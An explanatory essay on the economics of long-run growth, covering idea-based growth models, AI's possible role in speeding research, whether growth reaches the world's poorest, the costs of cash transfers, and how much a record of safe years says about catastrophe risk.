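Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, bases his account of growth on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Every farmer in the world can plant a better variety of wheat once somebody has bred it, whereas only one farmer at a time can drive a particular tractor. More researchers find more ideas, and each idea can raise everyone's income. Income per person therefore depends on the number of researchers, and its growth depends on how fast that number rises.

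A common version of the model is

growth rate of A = α × S^λ / A^β

where A is productivity, S is research effort and α is a constant. The parameter λ describes the returns to research effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, the same number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever. If it is above 0, every advance makes the next one percent harder to achieve.

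Growth stays constant only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. Since S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S, and A^β at β times the growth rate of A, this gives

long-run growth of productivity = λ × growth of research effort / β

According to *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), American research effort grew 4.2 percent a year over the decades the paper covers and productivity grew 1.61 percent, a ratio (λ/β) of 0.38. At that ratio, if research effort grew only 1 percent a year, productivity growth would eventually settle at about 0.4 percent a year. Productivity would then double in about 180 years, compared with 43 at the earlier pace.

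Growth in research effort will probably slow eventually. A country can raise the share of its workers who do research, but that share can't pass 100 percent, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Jones concludes that American growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. Rising schooling, a better match between people and jobs, and a growing share of workers in research all pushed it up, but each of these can raise growth only temporarily.

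He also sees forces in the other direction. For most of their history, China and India were too poor to give talented people a chance to do research, and barriers kept many women from becoming inventors. Bringing in these "new Einsteins" could keep research effort growing for decades after the population of today's rich countries stops growing.

### How much harder have ideas become?

The main evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They measured research effort by dividing spending on research by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. They then divided the productivity growth rate by this number to get research productivity.

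In the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity (growth per unit of research effort) fell 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since productivity growth fell by less than half. Computer chips are the clearest case. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but each doubling now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

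| Area | Yearly change in research productivity | Years for it to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole American economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 21, or no fall | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial, 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 | not comparable |
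| Sales of listed companies, over three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

Chips look worse than the whole economy in the second column and much better in the last. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because chips improved quickly, by about 35 percent a year. Each doubling of the number of transistors made further growth only about 15 percent harder (2^0.2), while a doubling of productivity in the whole economy made further growth more than ten times harder (2^3.4). An industry with a low β can keep growing fast for a long time if it can keep raising its research budget, as chip makers did.

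Research productivity hasn't declined everywhere. One of the two measures for cotton shows it rising, and the years of life saved per publication in cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell. The data for the whole economy are also rough, because the spending figures include software, music, books and films along with laboratory research. But for computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found a large decline under every definition of research spending they tried, and the smallest was 8-fold.

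A more basic objection is that Bloom and colleagues measure ideas as percentage gains in productivity. If productivity rises by a constant amount each year, as Philippon finds, research seems by this measure to get less productive even if each researcher adds as much as before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

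The objection weakens their result without overturning it. Their figures imply that productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so if gains are measured in fixed amounts, research productivity would have fallen about 14-fold instead of 41-fold. Even by that measure, the country needed many times more researchers to sustain constant yearly gains.

Even so, growth need not stop. Ideas were already getting harder to find during the decades of steady growth, and extra research made up for it.

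### What happens if the population shrinks

The long-run formula assumes that the number of researchers will grow. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) examines what happens if it falls. Women in rich countries and in China already have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population constant without immigration. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s at a little over 10 billion.

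Jones finds that a shrinking population produces fewer and fewer new ideas until income per person levels off, a result he calls the Empty Planet. His formula for the final level is

final income / today's income = (1 + g / (γ × η))^(γ/λ)

where g is today's growth in income per person, η is the rate at which the population shrinks, and γ is λ/β. If g and η are both 1 percent, γ is 1/3 and λ is 1, the result is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. With a lower λ it is about 1.9. Incomes would never rise more than 60 to 90 percent above today's. In a simpler model where ideas don't get harder to find, incomes would level off at 2.7 times today's.

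Knowledge would take between 85 and 133 years to get halfway to that ceiling, so the model gives no reason to expect growth to stop suddenly this century. If the population is constant rather than shrinking, there is no ceiling, and people keep finding ideas and getting richer, though ever more slowly.

Jones also finds that policy could prevent the decline. If a society adopts good policies on births early enough, population and income can both keep growing. If it waits too long, even the best policy from then on may leave it in decline. This result depends on strong assumptions about why people have children and how much a larger population is worth. Birth rates are also hard to forecast. Groups with high fertility could come to make up more of the population, for instance. The basic argument depends only on fewer researchers finding fewer ideas, and it holds unless something other than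 people can do research.

### Were the great inventions a one-time event?

Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, is pessimistic about future growth. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century after 1870 was unique. Electric light, running water, the car, the telephone and antibiotics changed almost every part of daily life, and many of these changes, such as putting plumbing in a house, could happen only once. Travel sped up from the horse to the jet, but airliners today fly no faster than they did around 1960.

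Gordon supports this with his estimates of total factor productivity, which grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6 percent from 1970 to 1994, 1.0 percent during the internet boom of 1994 to 2004, and 0.4 percent in the decade after that. He forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2040, but that the typical American household would gain far less because of ageing, stalled progress in schooling, rising inequality and public debt.

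Joel Mokyr, another economic historian at Northwestern, replies that science keeps providing better tools, from the microscope to the computer, so inventors can find ideas that were once out of reach. Past inventions are also a poor guide to future ones, since nobody in 1870 could have predicted antibiotics. Sceptics have underrated new technology before. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would prove no more important to the economy than the fax machine. At the time, America was already in a productivity boom that came in good part from information technology.

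Gordon accepts that this boom happened but, as Bloom and colleagues note, calls it temporary, and it did fade after about 2004. He also answers the common complaint that economic statistics omit the value of free online services. He says they omitted far more in the past, because they never included what clean water or the end of infectious disease was worth.

Gordon's forecast has so far been too low. Output per hour in American businesses has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since 2019. That period is short and includes a pandemic, and the internet boom lasted longer before it ended. His strongest evidence is still that growth was slower for most of the half-century after 1970, even as computers spread. His claim that nothing comparable will follow is much weaker.

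### The World Bank's "lost decade"

Official global forecasts already include some of the slowdown. The World Bank's *Falling Long-Term Growth Prospects* (2023), edited by Ayhan Kose and Franziska Ohnsorge, estimates that global potential growth fell from 3.5 percent a year in 2000–10 to 2.6 percent in 2011–21, and projects 2.2 percent for the years to 2030. Potential growth is how fast an economy can grow without overheating. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, warned that "a lost decade could be in the making". In January 2026 the Bank said that the 2020s were on track to be the weakest decade for global growth since the 1960s.

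The world's population is growing by nearly 1 percent a year, so 2.2 percent economic growth raises income per person by about 1.3 percent a year, enough to double it in a little over fifty years. In a "lost decade" of this kind, income per person still rises, but more slowly than before. The Bank expected potential growth in developing countries to be 4 percent a year, down from 6 percent in 2000–10.

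The Bank's economists gave several causes for the slowdown, including slower workforce growth, weaker investment and slower productivity growth. Population ageing, which slows workforce growth, is very hard to change within a decade, but investment and productivity depend partly on policy. They estimated that better policies, such as those that raise investment and bring more women into paid work, could add up to 0.7 percentage points to growth, bringing it slightly above its 2011–21 pace.

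### Can output grow while the damage shrinks?

Even with enough new ideas, growth could undermine the natural systems it depends on. In 2009 the Swedish environmental scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries, including limits for climate, biodiversity, fresh water and the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser. Each marks the level of human pressure above which they think the risk of serious and possibly irreversible change starts to rise. Researchers led by Katherine Richardson found in 2023 that humanity had crossed six of the boundaries, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported in 2025 that it had crossed a seventh, ocean acidification.

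Crossing a planetary boundary doesn't mean that collapse will follow. Critics point out that some of these problems are mainly local. Overusing a river in Spain doesn't dry up one in Brazil, so a single world total can mislead. The framework doesn't include an estimate of how much the damage will reduce income.

Economists' estimates of that cost vary widely for climate change. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for this work, put the loss from 3 degrees of warming at about 2 percent of world income. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that each degree lowers world output by 12 percent. Another 2024 study, by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues, projected a loss of 19 percent by mid-century, but Nature retracted it in December 2025 after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly affected the result.

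On most of these estimates, the average person still gets richer. If income per person grew by 1.3 percent a year for 75 years without further warming, it would reach 2.6 times today's level. If two more degrees of warming each cut income by 12 percent, it would reach about twice today's level, the same as losing about a third of a percentage point of growth every year. Hot, poor countries would lose much more than the average. The estimates are also based on past weather, so they can't include unprecedented changes such as the collapse of a major ocean current.

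The other half of the environmental dispute is about decoupling, meaning output growing faster than resource use or emissions. Relative decoupling, in which resource use or emissions still grow but more slowly than output, is common. Limiting climate change requires absolute decoupling, in which they fall while output grows.

Hickel and the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis argued in *Is Green Growth Possible?* (2019) that there was no evidence of absolute decoupling from resource use for the world as a whole. They accepted that carbon emissions could fall while the economy grew, but thought they were unlikely to fall fast enough. In 2023 Hickel and Jefim Vogel found that 11 of 36 rich countries had cut their emissions while growing between 2013 and 2019, even counting the emissions from making their imports. At the pace they achieved, those countries would need more than 220 years on average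 to cut emissions by 95 percent. Hickel wants rich countries, but not poor ones, to stop pursuing growth.

Defenders of green growth, such as Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, reply that these 11 countries disprove the claim that growth and emissions must rise together, and that cheap solar power, wind power and batteries should speed up the shift. Evidence since then supports them on the direction of change. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists that tracks the world's emissions, counted 35 countries whose fossil emissions fell over 2015–24 while their economies grew, about twice as many as in the decade before. World emissions still reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025.

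To cut emissions by 90 percent in thirty years, the world must reduce them by 7.4 percent a year. If the economy doesn't grow, emissions per dollar must fall at that same rate, and if it grows by 2 percent a year, they must fall by 9.2 percent a year. Both rates are several times faster than anything the world has achieved. Hickel is right that recent progress is far too slow, but ending growth, as he proposes, would make the task only about a fifth easier, and it would take away income that could pay for new power plants and grids.

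His case is stronger for materials. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of sand, metals, fuels and crops in 1970 and more than 106 billion tonnes in 2024. Economic output grew faster, so the world uses less material per dollar, but the total is still rising. The total is not a good guide to environmental health, whether it rises or falls, because a tonne of coal does more damage than a tonne of gravel.

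### If machines do the research

In the ideas model, the number of researchers sets the long-run growth rate only because researchers are people. If computers can do research, research effort can grow as fast as people build computers and improve the software. With λ/β at 0.38, 20 percent annual growth in research effort would raise productivity by 7.6 percent a year, almost five times the old rate.

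Growth could even keep speeding up. Better ideas would raise output, some of the extra output would buy more computers, and those computers would find more ideas. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked through such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, revisited them in 2021 and put the chance of "explosive" growth this century at more than 10 percent. He defined explosive growth as world economic growth of 30 percent a year, a rate at which the economy would double in under three years.

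The main objection is that bottlenecks would limit the gains. Suppose a research project is half watching experiments and half writing software, that both halves are necessary, and that AI can instantly do 79 percent of the first half and 25 percent of the second. People must still do 21 percent of one half and 75 percent of the other, so the project takes 48 percent as long as before. Even if AI did all the watching, the project would still take more than a third of its original time. Aghion and colleagues make the same point about a whole economy, where spending shifts towards whatever remains slow and scarce.

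In the model, a single doubling of research effort speeds up growth only temporarily. It eventually raises productivity by about 30 percent (a factor of 2^0.38), and then growth returns to its old rate. Permanently faster growth requires AI to keep taking over more of the work or to keep getting more capable.

The 79 and 25 percent in this example come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, on how the company's own researchers use AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 percent without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved checking training runs for problems, and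 at 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

That is very fast progress at work that only people could do two years ago. It does not yet show how much faster research has become, because OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. In a survey that posed a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the agents, which suggests that the agents are already very valuable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development. AI research is also unusually easy to automate, since most of it happens on computers. A drug trial or a field test of new wheat takes months however clever the researcher is.

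Other economists think AI will have a small effect on the economy even if it is useful. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably do within ten years, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on that work, about 14 percent. That gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade. The calculation is sensible, but its inputs are out of date because they reflect what AI could do in 2023. If AI did 20 percent of the work and cut its cost by 30 percent, the gain would be 6 percent, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. Acemoglu also left out AI's effect on research, which matters most in the growth models.

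So far, AI's measured effect on the economy is small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model to estimate that data centre construction has added about 0.3 percent to American output. Spending above the earlier trend reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but about 1 point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count as American output. Including the stock market boom brings the total effect to about 0.6 percent. He left out productivity gains, and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

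In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also judge that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in American productivity probably has causes older than generative AI, and they find that most firms use AI little or not at all. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson takes a more hopeful view of the same pickup. He says in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that firms are entering a "harvest phase".

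Brynjolfsson's argument relies on what he calls a J-curve. When firms adopt a major technology, they first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which official statistics mostly don't count as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Electric power is a precedent. Early factories drove their machines with belts from one large engine. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, says electric motors made a different kind of factory possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the building. The gains became large in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

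The J-curve is plausible, but its defenders can use it to explain away a missing effect indefinitely. The slow spread of electricity also shows why today's GDP figures can't refute the models of faster growth, which describe a world where machines do most research. The figures do count against the claim that the acceleration has already begun. Furman estimates that if the data centre boom and the gains in AI stocks both disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. Growth from ideas would be more durable, since an economy keeps its discoveries even when investors pull back.

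## Would faster technological progress reach the poorest?

If AI or bigger research budgets speed up growth, the countries that develop the technology will probably gain first. Supporters of acceleration expect everyone else to gain soon after. For a person living on $2 a day to benefit, the technology would have to raise average income in their country, and poor households would have to share in the rise. There is good evidence that poor households usually share in their own country's growth, but it is much less certain that faster growth in rich countries speeds up growth in poor ones.

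### Do the poor share in their country's growth?

Dollar and Kraay (2002), in *Growth Is Good for the Poor*, compared the incomes of the poorest fifth of people with average incomes in 92 countries over four decades. Simple arithmetic connects the two:

average income of the poorest fifth = 5 × their share of all income × average income

David Dollar and Aart Kraay, both World Bank economists, found that the share of income going to a country's poorest fifth doesn't systematically rise or fall as the country gets richer. When average income rises by 10 percent, the income of the poorest fifth therefore tends to rise by 10 percent too. A later version of the study covered 118 countries, and the result still held in the 2000s, according to GSDRC, a service that summarises development research.

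The same percentage growth adds much less money to a small income than to a large one. The table shows how long steady growth takes to bring someone up to the poverty line.

| Growth in consumption per year | From $1.95 to $3.00 a day | From $1.00 to $3.00 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 years | 110 years |
| 2% | 22 years | 55 years |
| 6% | 7 years | 19 years |

The charity Oxfam replied to an early version of the study in *Growth with Equity is Good for the Poor* (2000). It agreed that poverty can't fall for long without growth, but argued that the distribution of income decides how much the poor gain from it. By the formula, if average income rises by 20 percent while the share of the poorest fifth falls from 6 to 5 percent, the poorest gain nothing. Dollar and Kraay's result is an average over many countries, so it is consistent with such cases, and with countries where the poor gained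 faster than everyone else.

Dollar and Kraay also found that the poorest people's share of income doesn't vary with measures of policies meant to help them. This is poor evidence against any particular programme, because such measures are crude when they have to cover dozens of countries. Dollar and Kraay also admitted in their 2001 working paper that relatively little was known about why the share differs between countries and over time.

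### How technology spreads between countries

Dollar and Kraay's result concerns growth within a country, so it can't show whether an invention in California raises incomes in Madagascar. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, examined the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster.

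In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri then found that poor countries now get new technologies much sooner after rich ones than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. For example, two countries might build their first power stations in the same year, but thirty years later one has wired every home and factory and the other has wired a tenth of them. Comin and Mestieri attribute the growing income gap between rich and poor countries in the twentieth century mainly to such differences in use.

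AI seems to be spreading in the same way. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) shows that ChatGPT reached users much faster than the internet did, and that AI adoption among firms in developing countries has risen quickly to match the American rate. Those countries still lag on other measures, and the gaps are wider for more complex uses and between small and large firms.

Some technologies, such as vaccines, have reached very poor people on a large scale. *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), by Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender, estimates that high-yielding crop varieties raised yields in developing countries by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. They estimate that delaying these varieties by ten years would have reduced those countries' GDP per person in 2010 by 17 percent.

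The Green Revolution is an impressive case for faster innovation, but it supports speeding up research on poor people's problems more than research in general. Plant breeders had to develop the new varieties specifically for tropical farms, largely with public and charitable money. They began with wheat and rice, so the many Africans who grew cassava, sorghum or millet gained later and less.

### Why the poorest seem to have gained so little

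The World Bank reported in November 2026 that average world consumption had risen by about 70 percent since 1990, from $13 to $22 a day. The average among extremely poor people rose by about 10 percent, from $1.80 to $1.95. The two averages grew at similar rates until about 2005, but the average for the extremely poor has fallen over the past decade.

Much of the contrast in these figures between global growth and the poor's apparent lack of progress comes from how the poor are defined. Anyone whose consumption passes $3.00 is no longer counted, so their gains drop out of the group's average. That average can never exceed $3.00, so it could have risen from $1.80 by 67 percent at most, less than the world's 70 percent.

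The effect is strong in the lognormal model. In a country with a Gini coefficient of 0.5 and a mean income of $3.50, people below the line live on $1.47 on average. If every income doubles, those still below the line average $1.77, and if every income doubles again, they average $2.00. Everyone's income has then quadrupled, but the average among the poor has risen by only 36 percent.

The average among the poor can also fall without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose 100 poor people in India live on $2.50 a day and 100 in the Democratic Republic of Congo live on $1.50, so the average is $2.00. If the Indians then rise above the poverty line and nothing changes in Congo, the average for those still poor falls to $1.50. Something like this happened as extreme poverty became concentrated in Africa. The 10 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much the people who were poor in 1990 have gained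 since, because a great many of them have left the group.

The Bank also ranks people in each region from poorest to richest and compares the same position in two different years, such as the poorest tenth in 2000 and the poorest tenth in 2019. This avoids part of the problem, because nobody drops out by crossing a poverty line. Between 2000 and 2019, consumption grew at nearly every level in all six regions, including among poorer Africans. Between 2019 and 2025, poorer Africans' gains almost stopped, poorer households in South Asia still did fairly well, and consumption fell among the poorest in the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan.

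Even these comparisons don't follow individuals, and each region combines many countries. If the population grows fastest in a region's poorest country, the region's poorest tenth can look stagnant even if every country in the region improves.

Another measure, the Prosperity Gap, is the average factor by which incomes would have to rise to reach $28 a day. A person on $2 counts as 14 and a person on $14 as 2, so gains among the very poor weigh most, and people still count after they pass the $3.00 poverty line. According to the World Bank, the gap halved between 1990 and 2013, or about 3 percent a year, and has narrowed by barely 1 percent a year since. Poor people shared in global growth for two decades, and their more recent slowdown is real. Rich economies kept growing after 2013, but that was not enough to keep incomes rising in countries held back by war, debt or weak government.

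### Could AI do better?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has expressed some of the most ambitious hopes for AI in poor countries. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of AI-accelerated technologies. Sub-Saharan Africa would then reach China's present income per person within five to ten years. Amodei was less confident of this than of AI's promise in biology, and named corruption as an obstacle.

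After adjusting for prices, Chinese incomes are roughly five times African ones. If African income per person grew 20 percent a year, it would reach that level in about nine years. At South Korea's average pace from 1950 to 2015, it would take 34 years. No large group of countries has ever grown at close to 20 percent a year for a decade, and China averaged about 10 percent in its best decade. Such growth can't be ruled out, since no country has had such technology before, but the way past technologies spread gives little reason to expect it.

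The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments act fast on power, internet access and skills. It finds that generative AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 percent in rich ones. Only 4.5 percent of jobs in developing countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in rich ones.

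Those numbers are hard to reconcile with a century's progress in a decade. Even if all of the 16.2 percent of jobs became a quarter more productive, output would rise by about 4 percent, the equivalent of two years of growth at 2 percent. The calculation leaves out new medicines, better crops and better public services, so the claim of a century's progress depends on those. The Bank expects a much smaller productivity gain in developing countries than in rich ones if their use of AI stays at current levels.

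Much of the hope rests on what the Bank calls "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work by text message, voice call or basic phone. India's government, for example, sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 2025. Experiments have tested other uses:

| Setting | What people received | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian secondary schools, World Bank study, 2025 | Six weeks of after-school English lessons with an AI tutor | English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, with larger gains for students who were already doing well |
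| Fifteen clinics in Nairobi, OpenAI and Penda Health, 2025 | An AI tool that checked clinicians' decisions | 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, but no clear difference in how patients said they recovered |
| Small businesses in Kenya, Otis and colleagues, 2024 | Business advice from an AI system over WhatsApp | No average gain: stronger businesses did better, and weaker ones did about 10 percent worse |

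The Nigerian result is large for six weeks, though part of it may come from the extra hours of supervised lessons. The Kenyan businesses used a model that is now far out of date, so newer models may give better advice. In both the Nigerian and the business experiments, the people who started ahead gained most, so AI may not automatically help the poorest. Evidence on health is especially thin. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

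Many of the poorest people also lack the means to use the tools. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet, according to the World Bank. The world's 24 poorest economies have less than a tenth of one percent of global data centre capacity, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). The shortage of data centres matters less for now, because a farmer with a phone can use a model that runs in another country. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, likewise says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers".

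A greater danger is that AI will close off the way poor countries used to catch up. South Korea, China and Bangladesh grew by using cheap labour to make clothes, toys and electronics for export, and India also exported software and call-centre services. In a 2020 model by Cristian Alonso and other economists at the International Monetary Fund, better robots widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Rich countries have higher wages, so they have more reason to install robots, and investment flows towards them.

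So far, the evidence shows a milder effect on jobs than that. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced far more jobs in high-income countries than in poorer ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But it also finds that generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, above all in exporting firms, which provide the jobs that the export route depends on.

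Who owns AI will also affect who gains from it. According to the World Bank, only a few firms capture the value in the AI supply chain, and the share of notable new models that anyone can download has fallen steadily since 2020. A poor country that rents AI from a foreign company keeps the benefit minus the price, so it gains much more if several suppliers compete.

### What it would cost to pay people directly

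Rich countries could also give poor people money, and there is strong evidence that this helps. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), Michael Walker and colleagues studied an experiment in 653 Kenyan villages, where more than 10,500 poor households each received a single payment of $1,000. Infant deaths fell by 48 percent, and fell most in households near a facility with a doctor.

Raising all 811 million extremely poor people exactly to the poverty line would cost about $310 billion a year in PPP dollars. A dollar exchanged at market rates buys perhaps two to three times as much in poor countries, so donors would need between $100 billion and $155 billion, before adjusting for inflation since 2021. These figures assume that someone knows exactly what each person consumes.

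Nobody knows exactly who is poor, because household surveys typically reach between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 people in a country. If ten people in a village of 100 each fall $1 a day short of the poverty line, officials with perfect information would spend $10 a day. If they can only narrow the search to 40 people who look equally poor, giving each of them $1 costs $40 a day.

Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, estimated the size of this problem in 34 countries with 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people. They trained algorithms on household surveys to predict need from things officials can check, such as housing materials, then tested the resulting payments on households not used in the training. At the old poverty line of $2.15 a day, cutting the poverty rate to 1 percent in every country would cost $211 billion a year, compared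 with $52 billion with perfect information. At the $3.00 line, it would cost $347 billion.

The estimated cost of reducing the world's poverty rate to 1 percent is $304 billion a year, or 0.28 percent of world GDP, at the old poverty line. If the new line raises the cost by the same proportion as in the 34 countries, the total would be about $500 billion, or nearly half a percent of world GDP. Reaching the last 1 percent would cost far more, because it would require paying nearly everyone.

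The cost of transfers depends heavily on their design. Giving every recipient in a country the same amount raises the cost by 39 percent, and choosing recipients only by where they live raises it by 45 percent. In the very poorest countries, paying everyone costs little more than careful targeting because most people there are poor. In Togo, targeting by satellite images alone costs 18 percent more than targeting by survey answers, but combining the two costs 6 percent less than using survey answers alone, so better prediction technology can make transfers cheaper. Delivery is a small expense by comparison, with registration at $1 to $3 per household and payment fees of up to about 3 percent.

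Sahoo and colleagues leave out what such sums would do to a whole economy. The payments average 16 percent of a country's GDP, more than twice the aid these countries received in 2023. Such inflows could push up the exchange rate and make a country's exports more expensive, which would hurt the firms it needs to grow. Spending by recipients can also help the local economy. Dennis Egger and colleagues, who studied the same Kenyan payments, estimated that each $1 sent to a village expanded its economy by about $2.50. But those villages could buy goods from the rest of Kenya. If everyone in a country received money at once, more of it might go into higher prices.

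Few of the poorest countries could pay to end extreme poverty themselves. *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030* (2024) cites a calculation by Chris Hoy and Andy Sumner that a national tax of up to 50 percent on income above $10 a day could not end extreme poverty in countries where GDP per person was below $2,000 a year.

Waiting for growth would not make the transfers much cheaper. Using poverty forecasts, Sahoo and colleagues find that the global cost falls by only about a sixth between 2023 and 2030. The transfers would also have to be paid every year until recipients earned enough on their own, and officials would have to keep updating their lists of recipients because people often move in and out of extreme poverty.

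Rich countries could afford it, since the world spends about 2.2 percent of its GDP on alcoholic drinks. Sahoo and colleagues cite an early 2026 survey in which 73.5 percent of people in nine rich countries said they would support giving 0.5 percent of national income to governments in poor countries. But people can tell a pollster they support aid without paying for it, and aid budgets have been shrinking.

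## Does a long record of progress make catastrophe unlikely?

Projections of poverty, income and life expectancy all assume that no catastrophe interrupts them. Ordinary forecast errors don't test that assumption, because a forecast with a slightly wrong growth rate still describes a world that carries on much as before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example of this problem in *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then one day wrings its neck. Russell accepted that repetition makes an expectation more probable, though never certain. He added that a probability always depends on what else one knows. A chicken that knew why people keep chickens would draw a different conclusion from being fed every day.

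In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Nassim Taleb (2008) describes a turkey that is fed for 1,000 days. Its statistical confidence that humans care about turkeys grows with every meal and is highest just before it is slaughtered. Taleb published the essay in September 2008, as banks were collapsing. A friend of his had bought a package of subprime loans because thirty years of history seemed to show that the trade was safe.

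### What 200 safe years can rule out

Suppose that a catastrophe large enough to end the whole run of progress has the same chance p of happening every year. The chance of getting through 200 years without one is (1 − p)^200. A 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/200 = 1.5% a year

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, so the shortcut works for any long record without an event. Taleb uses the same factor when he says that judging a once-in-1,000-days event takes about 3,000 days of data. At 1.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next century is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78 percent.

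| Yearly risk | Chance of 200 years without a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 39% |
| 1.5% | 5% | 78% |

The 1.5 percent figure is the highest yearly risk that the record doesn't rule out, not a best estimate. Two safe centuries are still evidence of a lower risk, since they are about 20 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.01 percent as if it is 1.5 percent. Someone who began by finding those two values equally plausible should now be 95 percent confident in the lower one. But the same record is only 1.2 times as likely at 0.01 percent as at 0.1 percent, so it hardly helps distinguish a 1 percent chance of disaster this century from a 10 percent chance.

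Concluding that the risk of catastrophe is low requires evidence about what could cause one. An airline that has completed 200 flights without a crash hasn't shown that its risk is below 1.5 percent per flight. Passengers trust it because engineers understand aircraft and other airlines have flown millions of similar flights. We have no comparable record for civilizations with nuclear weapons, because we can observe only our own.

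The calculation also assumes that the risk never changes, which was the turkey's larger mistake. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so their record is 81 years long, and the same shortcut gives about 3.7 percent a year. A technology invented next year would have no record to calculate from.

### The age of our species

The record for natural dangers is a thousand times longer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to limit the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes. If that rate is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would make our survival a million times less likely than a negligible rate would, so they treat it as almost certainly too high. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would make it ten times less likely, so the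 true rate is probably lower. If they count the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, the probable limit drops to 1 in 870,000.

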